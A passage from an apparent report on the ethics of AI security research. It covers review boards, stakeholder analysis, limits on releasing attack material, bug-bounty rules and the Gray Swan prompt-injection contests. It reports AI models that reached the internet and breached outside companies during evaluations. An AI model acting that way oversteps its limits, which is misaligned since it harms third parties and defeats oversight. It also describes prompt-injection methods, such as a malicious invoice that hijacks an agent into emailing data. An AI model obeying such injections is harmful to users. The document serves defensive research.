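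Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, note that boards may decline to review work on vulnerabilities for this reason, or may lack the expertise to judge it. They also discuss a case in which a board's ruling did not settle whether the research was acceptable. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to test whether such changes could be accepted, without asking the developers for consent. Peer reviewers told the researchers to consult their board, which ruled that the work was not human-subjects research. A leading conference accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after the Linux developers objected.

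An institutional review board (IRB) would have a clearer role if an agent study involved people, for instance by testing whether employees notice when an assistant leaves something out of a summary. But one of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees said a reply can take three months, and some researchers outside the United States have no board to ask. USENIX Security, a leading academic security conference, told authors for 2026 that IRB approval does not replace their own ethical analysis.

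### Review inside companies and institutes

An AI lab is in some ways well placed to review its own staff's attack research, because it can test an attack on its unreleased models and knows whether a fix is coming. But it also has a commercial interest in how its products look, so outsiders have reason to ask how it decides what to publish.

Research on security ethics contains little about this. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, including some from industry. One said that companies don't usually have an ethics department to contact, and that their own project got board approval only through a university partner. Another thought academia was overly cautious and industry "dramatically under-cautious". Both were talking about industry in general, so their remarks are weak evidence about AI labs. The MLCommons consortium described showing its jailbreak results and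 disclosure plan to outside experts, but that account covers one project, not a standing procedure.

### The Menlo Report and stakeholder analysis

Ethics rules in security research commonly refer to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts principles from medical research to computing, where a single experiment can affect far more people much faster. It has four principles:

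- **Respect for persons** covers informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people. A researcher should not test the malicious invoice on a stranger's accounts assistant.
- **Beneficence** means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the burdens and who gains. Warning only a vendor's largest customers would be questionable on this ground.
- **Respect for law and public interest** includes complying with laws, such as those on data protection.

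The department has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced it. Few authors cite it by name. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers published in 2024 at the four top security conferences and found that 36 named the report, while 251 discussed matters that fit its principles. Another 839 did not discuss ethics at all, but most of these had less reason to, since they were theoretical papers, system designs and similar work that reported no specific vulnerability and studied no people.

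USENIX Security turned the principles into a procedure. Its 2025 guidelines required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but prescribed no particular method. For 2026 it asked every author for a stakeholder-based ethics analysis of up to one page, or a justified alternative. Authors had to identify everyone their work might affect, including themselves, and explain how the experiments and the publication might affect each group. They also had to list the harms they had reduced and those that remained, and to justify separately the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it. The conference warned that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

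Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* to help authors meet this requirement. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who are involved in the research, from indirect ones, who may feel its consequences later. Their list includes attackers. This makes authors think about what an attacker would do with the paper, even though researchers owe attackers nothing.

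### What an analysis contains for an agent attack

For the malicious invoice, an analysis might contain the following.

| Stakeholder | Effect of testing | Effect of publication | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using the assistant | None, if the researcher uses a private account | Attackers may target them, but they learn to require approval for outgoing email | Tell the vendor first and publish the workaround |
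| Their customers | None, if the records are invented | Thieves may take their data, and they can do little to prevent it | Withhold the invoice text until the vendor has made a repair |
| The assistant's maker | Some computing cost and staff time | Bad publicity, but also better information for a repair | Keep tests small and share full details privately |
| Makers of similar assistants | None | A useful warning, though perhaps their first | Contact the known ones before publishing |
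| The research team | Possible breach of the terms of service | Legal or professional trouble | Check the terms and the law beforehand |
| Attackers | None | They learn that the weakness exists | Leave out material they could copy |

These steps don't prevent all harm. A small company the researcher doesn't know about may have built a similar assistant, and it would learn of the weakness at the same time as attackers. The researcher would have to admit this and explain why publication is still worthwhile.

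*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) includes an analysis of this kind for attacks in which a safety check approves one action by an agent and the agent's software carries out another. The stakeholders it identifies are the users of affected agents, the maintainers of the software, the companies whose models the researchers used, and the operators of servers that supply agents with tools. The researchers tested only accounts and machines they owned. They acknowledge that their description helps attackers, but argue that defenders can't fix a class of failure without a name for it, and that earlier security notices treated each case as a separate bug. While a maintainer is working on a report, the paper refers to the affected component by a letter, and the public files omit the inputs that trigger the failure.

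The researchers also rely on a defence that stopped every attack they built. This supports publication, although attackers may find ways around the defence. The letters offer limited protection because a skilled attacker could test popular components for the failure the paper describes.

*Log-To-Leak* (2026) shows how the analysis of a weakness can affect who should be notified. In this attack, the operator of a malicious tool server gets an agent to finish the user's task while sending the operator a record of the interaction. The paper attributes the weakness to how agents interpret third-party tool descriptions rather than to a defect in one vendor's product. Even if that is right, agent developers and model providers still need to know about it, and the paper lists both as stakeholders.

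### Ethics committees at conferences

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied ethics review at the four top security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. They analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms and interviewed 20 researchers, half senior and half junior. One co-author, Ben Stock, was also a programme co-chair of USENIX Security 2026, according to the conference's *Announcement and Call for Papers*, so the study is partly an insider's account.

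USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its 2013 call for papers, in a single sentence. In 2022, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P set up the first research ethics committees. Some interviewees linked this to the controversy over the Linux paper. NDSS now has a committee too, while CCS leaves ethical review to the chairs of its subject tracks.

An ethics review usually begins when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. One or two members of the ethics committee read it, ask the authors questions through the submission system and make a recommendation. The programme chairs make the decision, as the committee has no formal power to reject the paper. The chairs have occasionally published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page, but copies on preprint servers often lack the statement.

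Interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers may miss an ethical problem, so the committee never sees the paper. The committee also reviews papers too late to prevent harmful experiments. This matters somewhat less for attacks on AI agents, where researchers can often test safely on their own accounts and much of the danger comes from what they release. However, USENIX Security lets authors post preprints and disclose vulnerabilities publicly during review, so its committee may be judging an attack that is already public. Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere, and one interviewee had seen one of the four conferences accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

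Three junior interviewees wanted to consult a committee before starting their research. At least four senior ones thought committees lacked the capacity, and two recalled an earlier advice service that had closed because few people used it.

USENIX Security lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper until the first day of the conference. Final versions of papers from the first 2026 submission round were due in mid-January, so an embargo could delay their publication by almost seven months, until 12 August.

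### Why the ethics appendix became optional

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but only USENIX Security required a stakeholder analysis of every paper.

The conference's earlier requirement for an ethics section had caught many authors off guard. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of submissions were rejected in the first round for the 2025 conference, mainly because they lacked ethics sections. One programme chair told them that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had language models write the section. More than half of the interviewees still said that ethics sections helped them think about their research.

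USENIX Security's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) made the appendix optional but "strongly encouraged" for 2027. The organisers did not directly explain the change. The closest they came was to say that they expect most papers to use established methods and need only "limited ethical analysis", so authors and reviewers can save their effort for new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and may ask for more information, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

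Making the ethics appendix optional should spare many authors an unnecessary page. But one of the main arguments Hantke and colleagues' interviewees gave for a compulsory section was that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. Those authors are the least likely to write an optional appendix.

### Rules that require authors to share their attacks

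An ethics analysis may lead authors to withhold an attack that open-science rules push them to publish. For 2026, USENIX Security required authors to share their artefacts (the code, datasets and other files needed to check a paper) when they submitted the paper. Under the *Ethics and open science policy* on the conference's artefact evaluation website, authors who don't share artefacts publicly and permanently face immediate rejection, even if their paper has been conditionally accepted. Taken alone, this policy would rule out a research-only release.

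As an exception, the full 2026 call let authors withhold artefacts to stop attackers from using a method before defences were in place, as long as they explained this in a compulsory "Open Science" appendix. The wording suits a software bug that is waiting for a patch. It is harder to apply to prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix, because nobody can say when the defences are in place.

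The 2026 rules also made acceptance depend on continued public access to any artefact that authors had provided at submission. Taken literally, this rule required authors who let reviewers examine a program for generating attacks to publish it later.

The 2027 call handles this better. The Open Science appendix is still compulsory, but authors can cite "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping an artefact private. The organisers ask them to submit it in confidence where possible and to note that it will not become public. Reviewers can then check that an attack works without the authors releasing it publicly. Authors who can't show the artefact even to reviewers, for instance because of a confidentiality agreement, must explain why.

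### What authors do in practice

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited the ethics reporting in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for carrying out cyberattacks. The agents in these papers are the attackers, not the targets, but the dilemma over release is similar because anyone who obtains such an agent can point it at a new target.

Half of the papers released something an attacker could use: 21 published their code and another six printed the attack prompts. Of the 27 that released neither, only four cited security or offered restricted access, and 23 did not mention availability. Caution may explain some of those 23 cases, but commercial reasons or code that was never tidied up may equally explain them.

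Of the papers, 57% acknowledged that their work could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete step against misuse, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Counting general security advice raises the share to 33%. Most papers (91%) described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Only four explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision, as USENIX Security required for 2026. However, most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, and an audit of published text misses precautions that authors didn't mention.

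In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make it help with hacking, and none mentioned reporting the bypass to the model's provider. Only one paper's researchers found new conventional vulnerabilities, and they did report them. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see bypassing safeguards as a routine by-product of their work rather than a finding. They also doubt that ethics rules will make much difference, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without addressing those harms.

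*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing systems. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, and none reported any coordinated disclosure. Many tested older downloadable models or models their researchers had trained, so there was often no live product to repair. The study's search terms also covered older attacks, such as hidden backdoors in models, and did not specifically target prompt injection or jailbreaks. Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so.

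The two audits differ sharply on releasing code. Lent and colleagues consider it a shortcoming that 36% of the papers they reviewed had no usable public code, because criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack while busy defenders may not. Happe and Cito treat public code as something attackers can use immediately. Both teams want authors to explain their decision, but 23 papers had no statement about code availability.

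## Limits on testing and on releasing attack material

Testing the malicious invoice on a working company could expose real customers' records. A researcher can learn much the same thing by testing it on their own account with invented records, which exposes nobody. Even a harmless test can produce harmful attack text, code and data, so the researcher must decide separately what to do with them.

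### Testing without real victims

Anthropic, for example, limits testing in its May 2026 rules for its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays for accepted reports of flaws. Researchers must open test accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, and label their web traffic with their HackerOne name. They may not attack anyone else's account, deceive staff or disrupt the service. They may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They may not keep any data, and must report any they come across by accident.

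In the invoice example, sending one made-up record to an outside address would be enough to prove that the attack works. It is harder to judge how little testing is enough inside a company's network, because a tester may not know what a stolen password gives access to until they use it.

Simulated victims avoid that problem but are less realistic. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the Gray Swan contest described earlier, contestants attacked agents that worked on copies of open-source code, mock booking sites and invented messages. They succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, with a language model or a prepared script simulating the outside service. The success rate was 2.51% against coding agents, whose scenarios drew on records of real coding sessions. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic material may more closely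 resemble the models' safety training data. If so, a crude simulation can make an agent look more vulnerable than it is.

Simulation may also miss weaknesses in finished products. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested attacks that lie dormant until the user says or does something ordinary. In simulated banking, travel and office applications, these attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on average across seven models. In 30 trials on each of nine commercial agents, including OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, they succeeded 43% to 83% of the time. The products ran different models and software, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to test the real product, using one's own account, before drawing conclusions about it.

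Tests on simulated victims can also harm real systems if the test network connects to them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet and breached three unnamed companies during cybersecurity evaluations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026). The earliest breach was in April. Anthropic had searched for such cases after OpenAI reported that two of its agents had entered servers at the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic says that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it adds for the public, and that none deliberately tried to escape its test environment. A researcher testing a hijacked agent runs a similar risk if the agent can reach any real system.

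Careful testing can leave an important question unanswered. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* examines nonexistent software packages that language models recommend, but the researcher registered none of the names. Registering harmless packages would have shown how many programmers install them, but it would have made those programmers unwitting subjects. The researcher instead asked PyPI Security, which protects the main registry of Python packages, to identify the names an outsider could register. PyPI Security answered that 41 were available but didn't list them. The study therefore measures how often models invent names, but provides little evidence of how often people install the packages they suggest.

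### What a safe harbour protects

A *safe harbour* is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules. Anthropic makes this promise to researchers who try in good faith to comply, but it alone decides whether they did. Researchers must also submit their reports without conditions, so anyone who demands payment before handing over the details loses the protection.

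A company's promise not to take legal action against researchers doesn't bind prosecutors, customers whose data a researcher saw, or other companies whose software the test passed through. Anthropic also makes its promise subject to its legal obligations. The promise covers only legal action, so a researcher could presumably still lose their account.

Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, while jailbreaks go to a separate email address. The safe harbour applies to research done under the bounty's rules, so it is unclear whether it also protects someone who jailbreaks Claude and reports it by email. An attack that hijacks an agent could fall into either category, depending on whether Anthropic attributes the flaw to the code or the model.

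HackerOne records separately whether a programme has its general "gold standard" safe harbour and whether it has one for AI research. It marked the gold standard as present for Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme, now closed, but left the AI field blank. It left both fields blank for the May 2026 bounty rules. A blank field doesn't prove that the protection is missing, but a researcher who depends on it may want to ask first. Anthropic gives an address for questions about whether planned research fits its rules.

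### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security start-up Cathedral disagreed publicly about whether an intrusion test had followed the rules. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Most public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic's statements and from the Washington Post, which saw a draft of Cathedral's report.

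Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic said Cathedral had first tried for several days to breach Anthropic's own software and failed.

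The two companies largely agree about what Cathedral reached. Anthropic said this was a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records, but not source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

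Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about Cathedral's conduct. The fullest account is the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty's rules, failing to truthfully disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating what the finding meant for national security. Cathedral answered that it had followed best practice in security research and kept its data access to an absolute minimum. In its draft report, Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for American companies.

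Under Anthropic's rules of May 2026, a tester may prove that a flaw exists but must avoid data that the flaw exposes. Reaching salaries and private messages appears to go beyond what the rules allow. Cathedral could reply that nobody can judge how serious an entry point is without seeing where it leads, or that its agents opened some files by accident, which the rules excuse if the researcher reports it. But Cathedral's published defence doesn't address the charge that its account was incomplete. A full log of the agents' actions would be the best evidence on both points.

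Under the rules, researchers are also asked not to tell outsiders about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. A newspaper saw the draft, but it is unclear from the press accounts how the newspaper got it or whether Anthropic had agreed.

The finding could be valuable even if Cathedral broke the rules. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

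Existing rules fit this case poorly because it involves outside software and AI agents. Anthropic can invite people to test its own systems, but it can't give permission on behalf of another company, so its safe harbour would not protect Cathedral from the software's maker. An agent can open many files before anyone checks what it is doing, so a promise of minimal access has to be built into its permissions beforehand. Anthropic's May rules mention reports written by AI and tools that generate heavy traffic, but they contain no specific limits for testing by agents.

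### Publishing everything

After the test, the authors decide how much of the attack material to release. Full publication does nothing to prevent misuse, and the authors can't undo it once others have copies, but it gives other researchers the most to work with. *The Range Shrinks* could compare models from 2026 with models from 2024 because an earlier team had published its prompts, package lists and code. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* ran its simulated tests in AgentDojo, an environment that other researchers had built for attacks on agents.

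*From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* gave verification and better defences as its two reasons for publishing its attack code. Verification is the stronger reason because it nearly always requires the original material, whereas defenders may need only part of it, or may need it only after a vendor has fixed the flaw.

### Publishing with the dangerous parts removed

Redaction removes whatever an attacker could copy but leaves readers the finding. It works best against people who would not or could not rebuild the missing part. The package study, for example, found 104 package names that all five tested models invented, and now withholds those that an outsider could register. This would hardly delay a determined criminal, who could ask the same models the same published questions. Doing so cost the researcher about $1,160.

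Withholding the list of names made the study's results harder to reproduce. Earlier versions of the study reported 127 shared names. When the researcher checked every name against the live registries in November 2026, the total fell to 104. Twenty-six of the names removed had come from correct code, in which a package's name differs from the name programmers use to load it. Readers who had only the total could not have noticed these mistakes. Socket, a security company that had received the list in confidence, caught two errors among the JavaScript names, which suggests that a few informed reviewers can replace some public checking, but not all of it.

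The list also leaked. On 29 April 2026 the researcher sent it privately to PyPI Security and Socket, but the next day put it in the study's public code repository by mistake. An open archive stored a copy, which people downloaded 20 times. The researcher noticed the mistake in July and deleted the folder containing the list in August, but left the list in the repository's history and the archive until 7 November. Someone else's public copy of the repository still contains it.

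The researcher then used the mistake to test whether publication had made a difference. Over about six months, people registered 1 of the 104 leaked names and 24 of the 2,178 names that had never been public, or about 1% of each group. Comparing only names of similar length and frequency also showed no increase. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were so small that the study could reliably have detected only an increase from 1% to about 10.5% or more. The list also had so few downloads that attackers may never have seen it. At least one person registered an unpublished name with malware, so keeping names unpublished did not prevent every attack.

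### Sharing on request

Releasing attack material only to researchers prevents anonymous copying while still letting others repeat the work. However, the authors must judge whether to trust strangers and remain reachable for years. Once they send the files, they have little control over where recipients store them or who else sees them.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts*, which restricts its attack generator in this way, illustrates the difficulty. Existing detectors missed its delayed attacks largely because nobody had trained them on any. Without a detector, the attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time in one set of tests. Older detectors retrained on the generator's output reduced this to about 8%, and the study's own detector reduced it to 3.0% while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless documents. That detector needed fewer than 8,000 training examples, half of them ordinary emails.

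The restricted material is therefore what a company would want for protecting its agents. The detector's improvement may be smaller in practice, since the same generator supplied both the training examples and the test attacks, and the detector isn't hardened against an attacker who adapts to it. Even so, a company that fails the vetting, or never hears of it, loses a useful defence. An attacker loses less, because the paper describes how the generator works and prints examples of its components. A skilled attacker could rebuild it with some programming, though the restriction does keep a finished tool from unskilled attackers.

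Readers can't always tell whether a restricted archive exists. Earlier versions of the package study stated that the researcher had deposited the models' raw answers in a controlled-access archive. The current version corrects this, stating that no such deposit existed and that verified researchers can request the answers by email.

### Sharing with the vendor alone

A researcher can also give the attack material only to the vendor, which keeps it out of public view during a repair. But other vendors with the same weakness get no test cases, and outsiders must trust the vendor when it announces that the attack no longer works. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, a security company, on Anthropic's response to Cathedral. He said the real measure of a repair is independent verification that the attack paths are closed.

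Vendors can also leak attack reports, which pass through email, ticketing systems and chat, often on software that other companies make. Cathedral reached Anthropic's Slack messages by that kind of route. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it found reports of unrepaired attacks there, but an intruder at any large AI developer would have reason to look for them. A researcher can reduce the risk by agreeing on a secure channel with the vendor and sending only what the vendor needs to reproduce the finding.

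### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, used several of these levels of release at once. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In each scenario, the contestant controlled one piece of outside text and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action without revealing it to the user.

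The organisers hid the models' names from contestants so that reputations would not influence the attacks. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply had concealed it. An attack succeeded only if it passed both checks. Contestants succeeded in about 3% of attempts overall. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model, in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, in 13. Because of the concealment requirement, the contest's success rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3% of cases, whether or not they hid it.

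Successful attacks on almost every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate until the end, so contestants showed no sign of running out. The organisers chose 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark, taking at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. The public received the text of only the 95 Qwen attacks that had failed on every closed model. Each partner lab received the text of attacks on its own models and on downloadable models, and the UK and US institutes received all the attack text.

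This arrangement keeps strangers from seeing the most dangerous text, the widely transferable attacks that had beaten Opus. The organisers were also right to give partner labs the attacks on downloadable models, since a lab can learn from them without seeing a rival's weaknesses. CAISI, which helped with the analysis methods, plans to use the data to improve its security tests and to advise on future contests.

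The 95 public attacks carry some risk despite the filter. The organisers generally ran each attack only once on each model, and an attack that works occasionally can easily fail once. If the results are independent, an attack with a 5% chance of success on each of the ten closed models in the transfer tests would still fail on all ten about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$) and so appear harmless to them. The filter removes attacks that transfer well, but it can't rule out weak transfer. It also protects only closed models. Companies that run Qwen or other downloadable models may be exposed to the published attacks, and some may never hear about them.

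Outsiders can use the public environment to try their own attacks, but they can't recalculate the contest's success rates. Even a partner lab can't check the full ranking, because it doesn't see the attacks on its closed competitors, so only the two government institutes can check it. It is also unclear whether every affected company received its share of the attacks. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the labs that collaborated on the contest, but not Google, although attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

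The contestants are the most likely source of a leak, because they wrote the attacks and may remember them even if the dataset is withheld. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four contestants had each written one entire family, so a single person could publish one of the most widely useful attacks in the collection. Dziemian and colleagues also released a little attack material in the paper. They describe the five families only in general terms, to prevent misuse, but elsewhere they print samples of real attack text for the three most successful strategies.

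### The earlier Gray Swan challenge

A larger contest in 2025 led to a simpler arrangement. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one month, expert attackers made 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models and caused over 60,000 violations of the agents' rules. That is a little over 3% of attempts, similar to the rate in the 2026 contest, but the two contests counted success differently. The 2025 contest didn't require attackers to hide what they had done. It also didn't cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen.

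The organisers turned the best attacks into a benchmark with a private leaderboard. They run the attacks on a model and publish only its score. Zou and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time across all the agents they tested, and that many transferred between models. This is a strong argument for secrecy, since publishing the attacks would have given people a set that worked against practically everyone's agents. A private leaderboard also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. But a developer can't learn much from a bad score without seeing the attacks, whereas the 2026 arrangement gave partner labs material they could use to make repairs.

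The organisers of both contests can keep their attacks secret only up to a point. To test a hosted model, they must send the attack text to the developer's servers, where it may remain in the logs. The developer could find it there and train on it, unless an agreement forbids this and the developer keeps to it. If the next score rose, outsiders would then have trouble telling whether the model had become safer or had just been trained on the test.

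## Where findings are reported and which ones vendors accept

If the researcher with the malicious invoice tells the assistant's maker, someone at the company has to receive the report and reproduce the attack. The company then decides whether it accepts that kind of flaw, grades the severity and, if it runs a bug bounty, sets a payment. Vendors designed these steps for ordinary software bugs, and AI findings can fail at any of them.

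The most complete evidence on vendors' rules comes from Piao and colleagues, who collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and tracked changes to them up to August 2025. They chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists and left out firms that merely put a chatbot on their website, so the sample leans towards established vendors. A small firm that built its accounting assistant on another company's model is probably less prepared than these figures suggest.

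### Finding somewhere to send the report

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even a security email address. The team searched bounty platforms, the companies' own sites and the standard file in which websites list security contacts. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too. Another 21 vendors provided little more than an address. About 16% had a disclosure programme that paid nothing, and 40% ran a bounty, although ten of the bounties were private, with rules visible only to invited researchers.

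Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. Data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel, though attackers may find those products harder to reach.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explained which AI reports they wanted and often gave examples. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, listed AI products or flaws in their ordinary policies with little explanation. The other eight, OpenAI and GitHub among them, sent AI issues to a separate form or address that paid nothing.
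- **Silent (115 vendors).** These had some way to report flaws but had not updated their policies to cover AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group consists of the 96 vendors with no channel and seven that refused AI reports.

The "restrictive" label is a little misleading, because only seven of the 103 vendors had considered AI reports and turned them away. Vendors may also fix AI flaws that their policies don't mention. The policy of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, didn't mention them, but the company fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run commands through its agent. Another 49 vendors with no stated position on AI flaws use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI categories to their submission forms. A researcher can file an AI report there but can't know beforehand whether the vendor wants it.

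The policies are also changing quickly. The earliest mention of AI that the team found was an exclusion Tripadvisor added in 2018. They date the first acceptance of prompt injection to Asana in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Willison coining the term in 2022. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. OpenAI has since begun paying for some of the reports it used to send elsewhere.

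### Getting the attack to work again

Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 require a working proof of concept and enough detail for staff to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are theoretical or false alarms. A company that receives many AI-written reports needs a filter like this, but prompt injections can be hard to reproduce because the same one may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Five vendors in the study gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI findings.

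OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, requires that an attack in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it is far above what an attacker needs. A malicious invoice that hijacks an agent one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker could keep sending it. An attack that meets the threshold can also appear to fail it in a small test. If an attack works 60% of the time and an engineer tries it five times, there is about a 32% chance that it will succeed in fewer than half of those tries. OpenAI may accept less reliable attacks with serious effects, but the researcher has to show that the result wasn't a one-off.

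A researcher can make an attack easier for the vendor to reproduce by reporting the number of attempts and successes, the dates and the full conversations. In its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft asks for the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked, so that staff can look it up. This is useful for a hosted model because the vendor may have changed the model since the researcher tested it.

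A reproducible attack may still count as a duplicate. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. That cause is usually an identifiable piece of code in ordinary software, but a vendor could argue that nearly all prompt injection attacks have the same cause, since models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

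Anthropic has a milder policy for Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks the user for permission before running commands. It is working on a broad fix for attacks that bypass this request, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Microsoft similarly may not pay for reports of attack patterns if it is already investigating broad mitigations. This approach makes sense because one general fix is usually better than dozens of narrow ones. But researchers can't check whether the vendor had begun the work before their report arrived, or whether the eventual fix will stop their particular attack.

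### Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies placed each kind of AI finding in or out of scope. These are some of the counts.

| Kind of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
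| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small and describe written rules, so they can't show how vendors treat the reports they receive. Still, it is fairly clear that, in general, vendors readily accept a finding described by the security rule it breaks and are much less willing to accept one described by what the model wrote.

The malicious invoice could go in several rows of the table. It gives a stranger access to data, it makes the assistant send an unauthorised message, and it works by prompt injection. A researcher would do well to begin the report with the leaked customer records and then explain the injection.

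Eight vendors excluded AI findings for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected. Five cited reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem directly.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to mitigate completely. The first argument is persuasive when a jailbreak only makes a chatbot rude, but not when the output helps someone build a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. The second argument, applied strictly, would also exclude prompt injection, but most policies that mention prompt injection accept it. The more likely reason for the difference is that a hijacked agent harms the vendor's own customers.

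Google wrote in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. It was explaining why abuse needs protections against exploitation at scale instead of a single fix, and it then accepted reports of abuse risks in all the services that its main reward programme covered. Piao and colleagues took their title from this statement, but they treat it as a typical reason for keeping content problems out of scope.

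The vendors' rules also match poorly with the AI failures that reach the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the roughly 320 publicly reported incidents that the team linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such issues. The comparison is limited because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and a vendor may fix a technical flaw without journalists hearing of it. Discriminatory output may also need a different remedy from a bounty. Piao and colleagues ask vendors only to provide a way to report it and to track the trends, not to put it in scope.

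### Current terms at four large vendors

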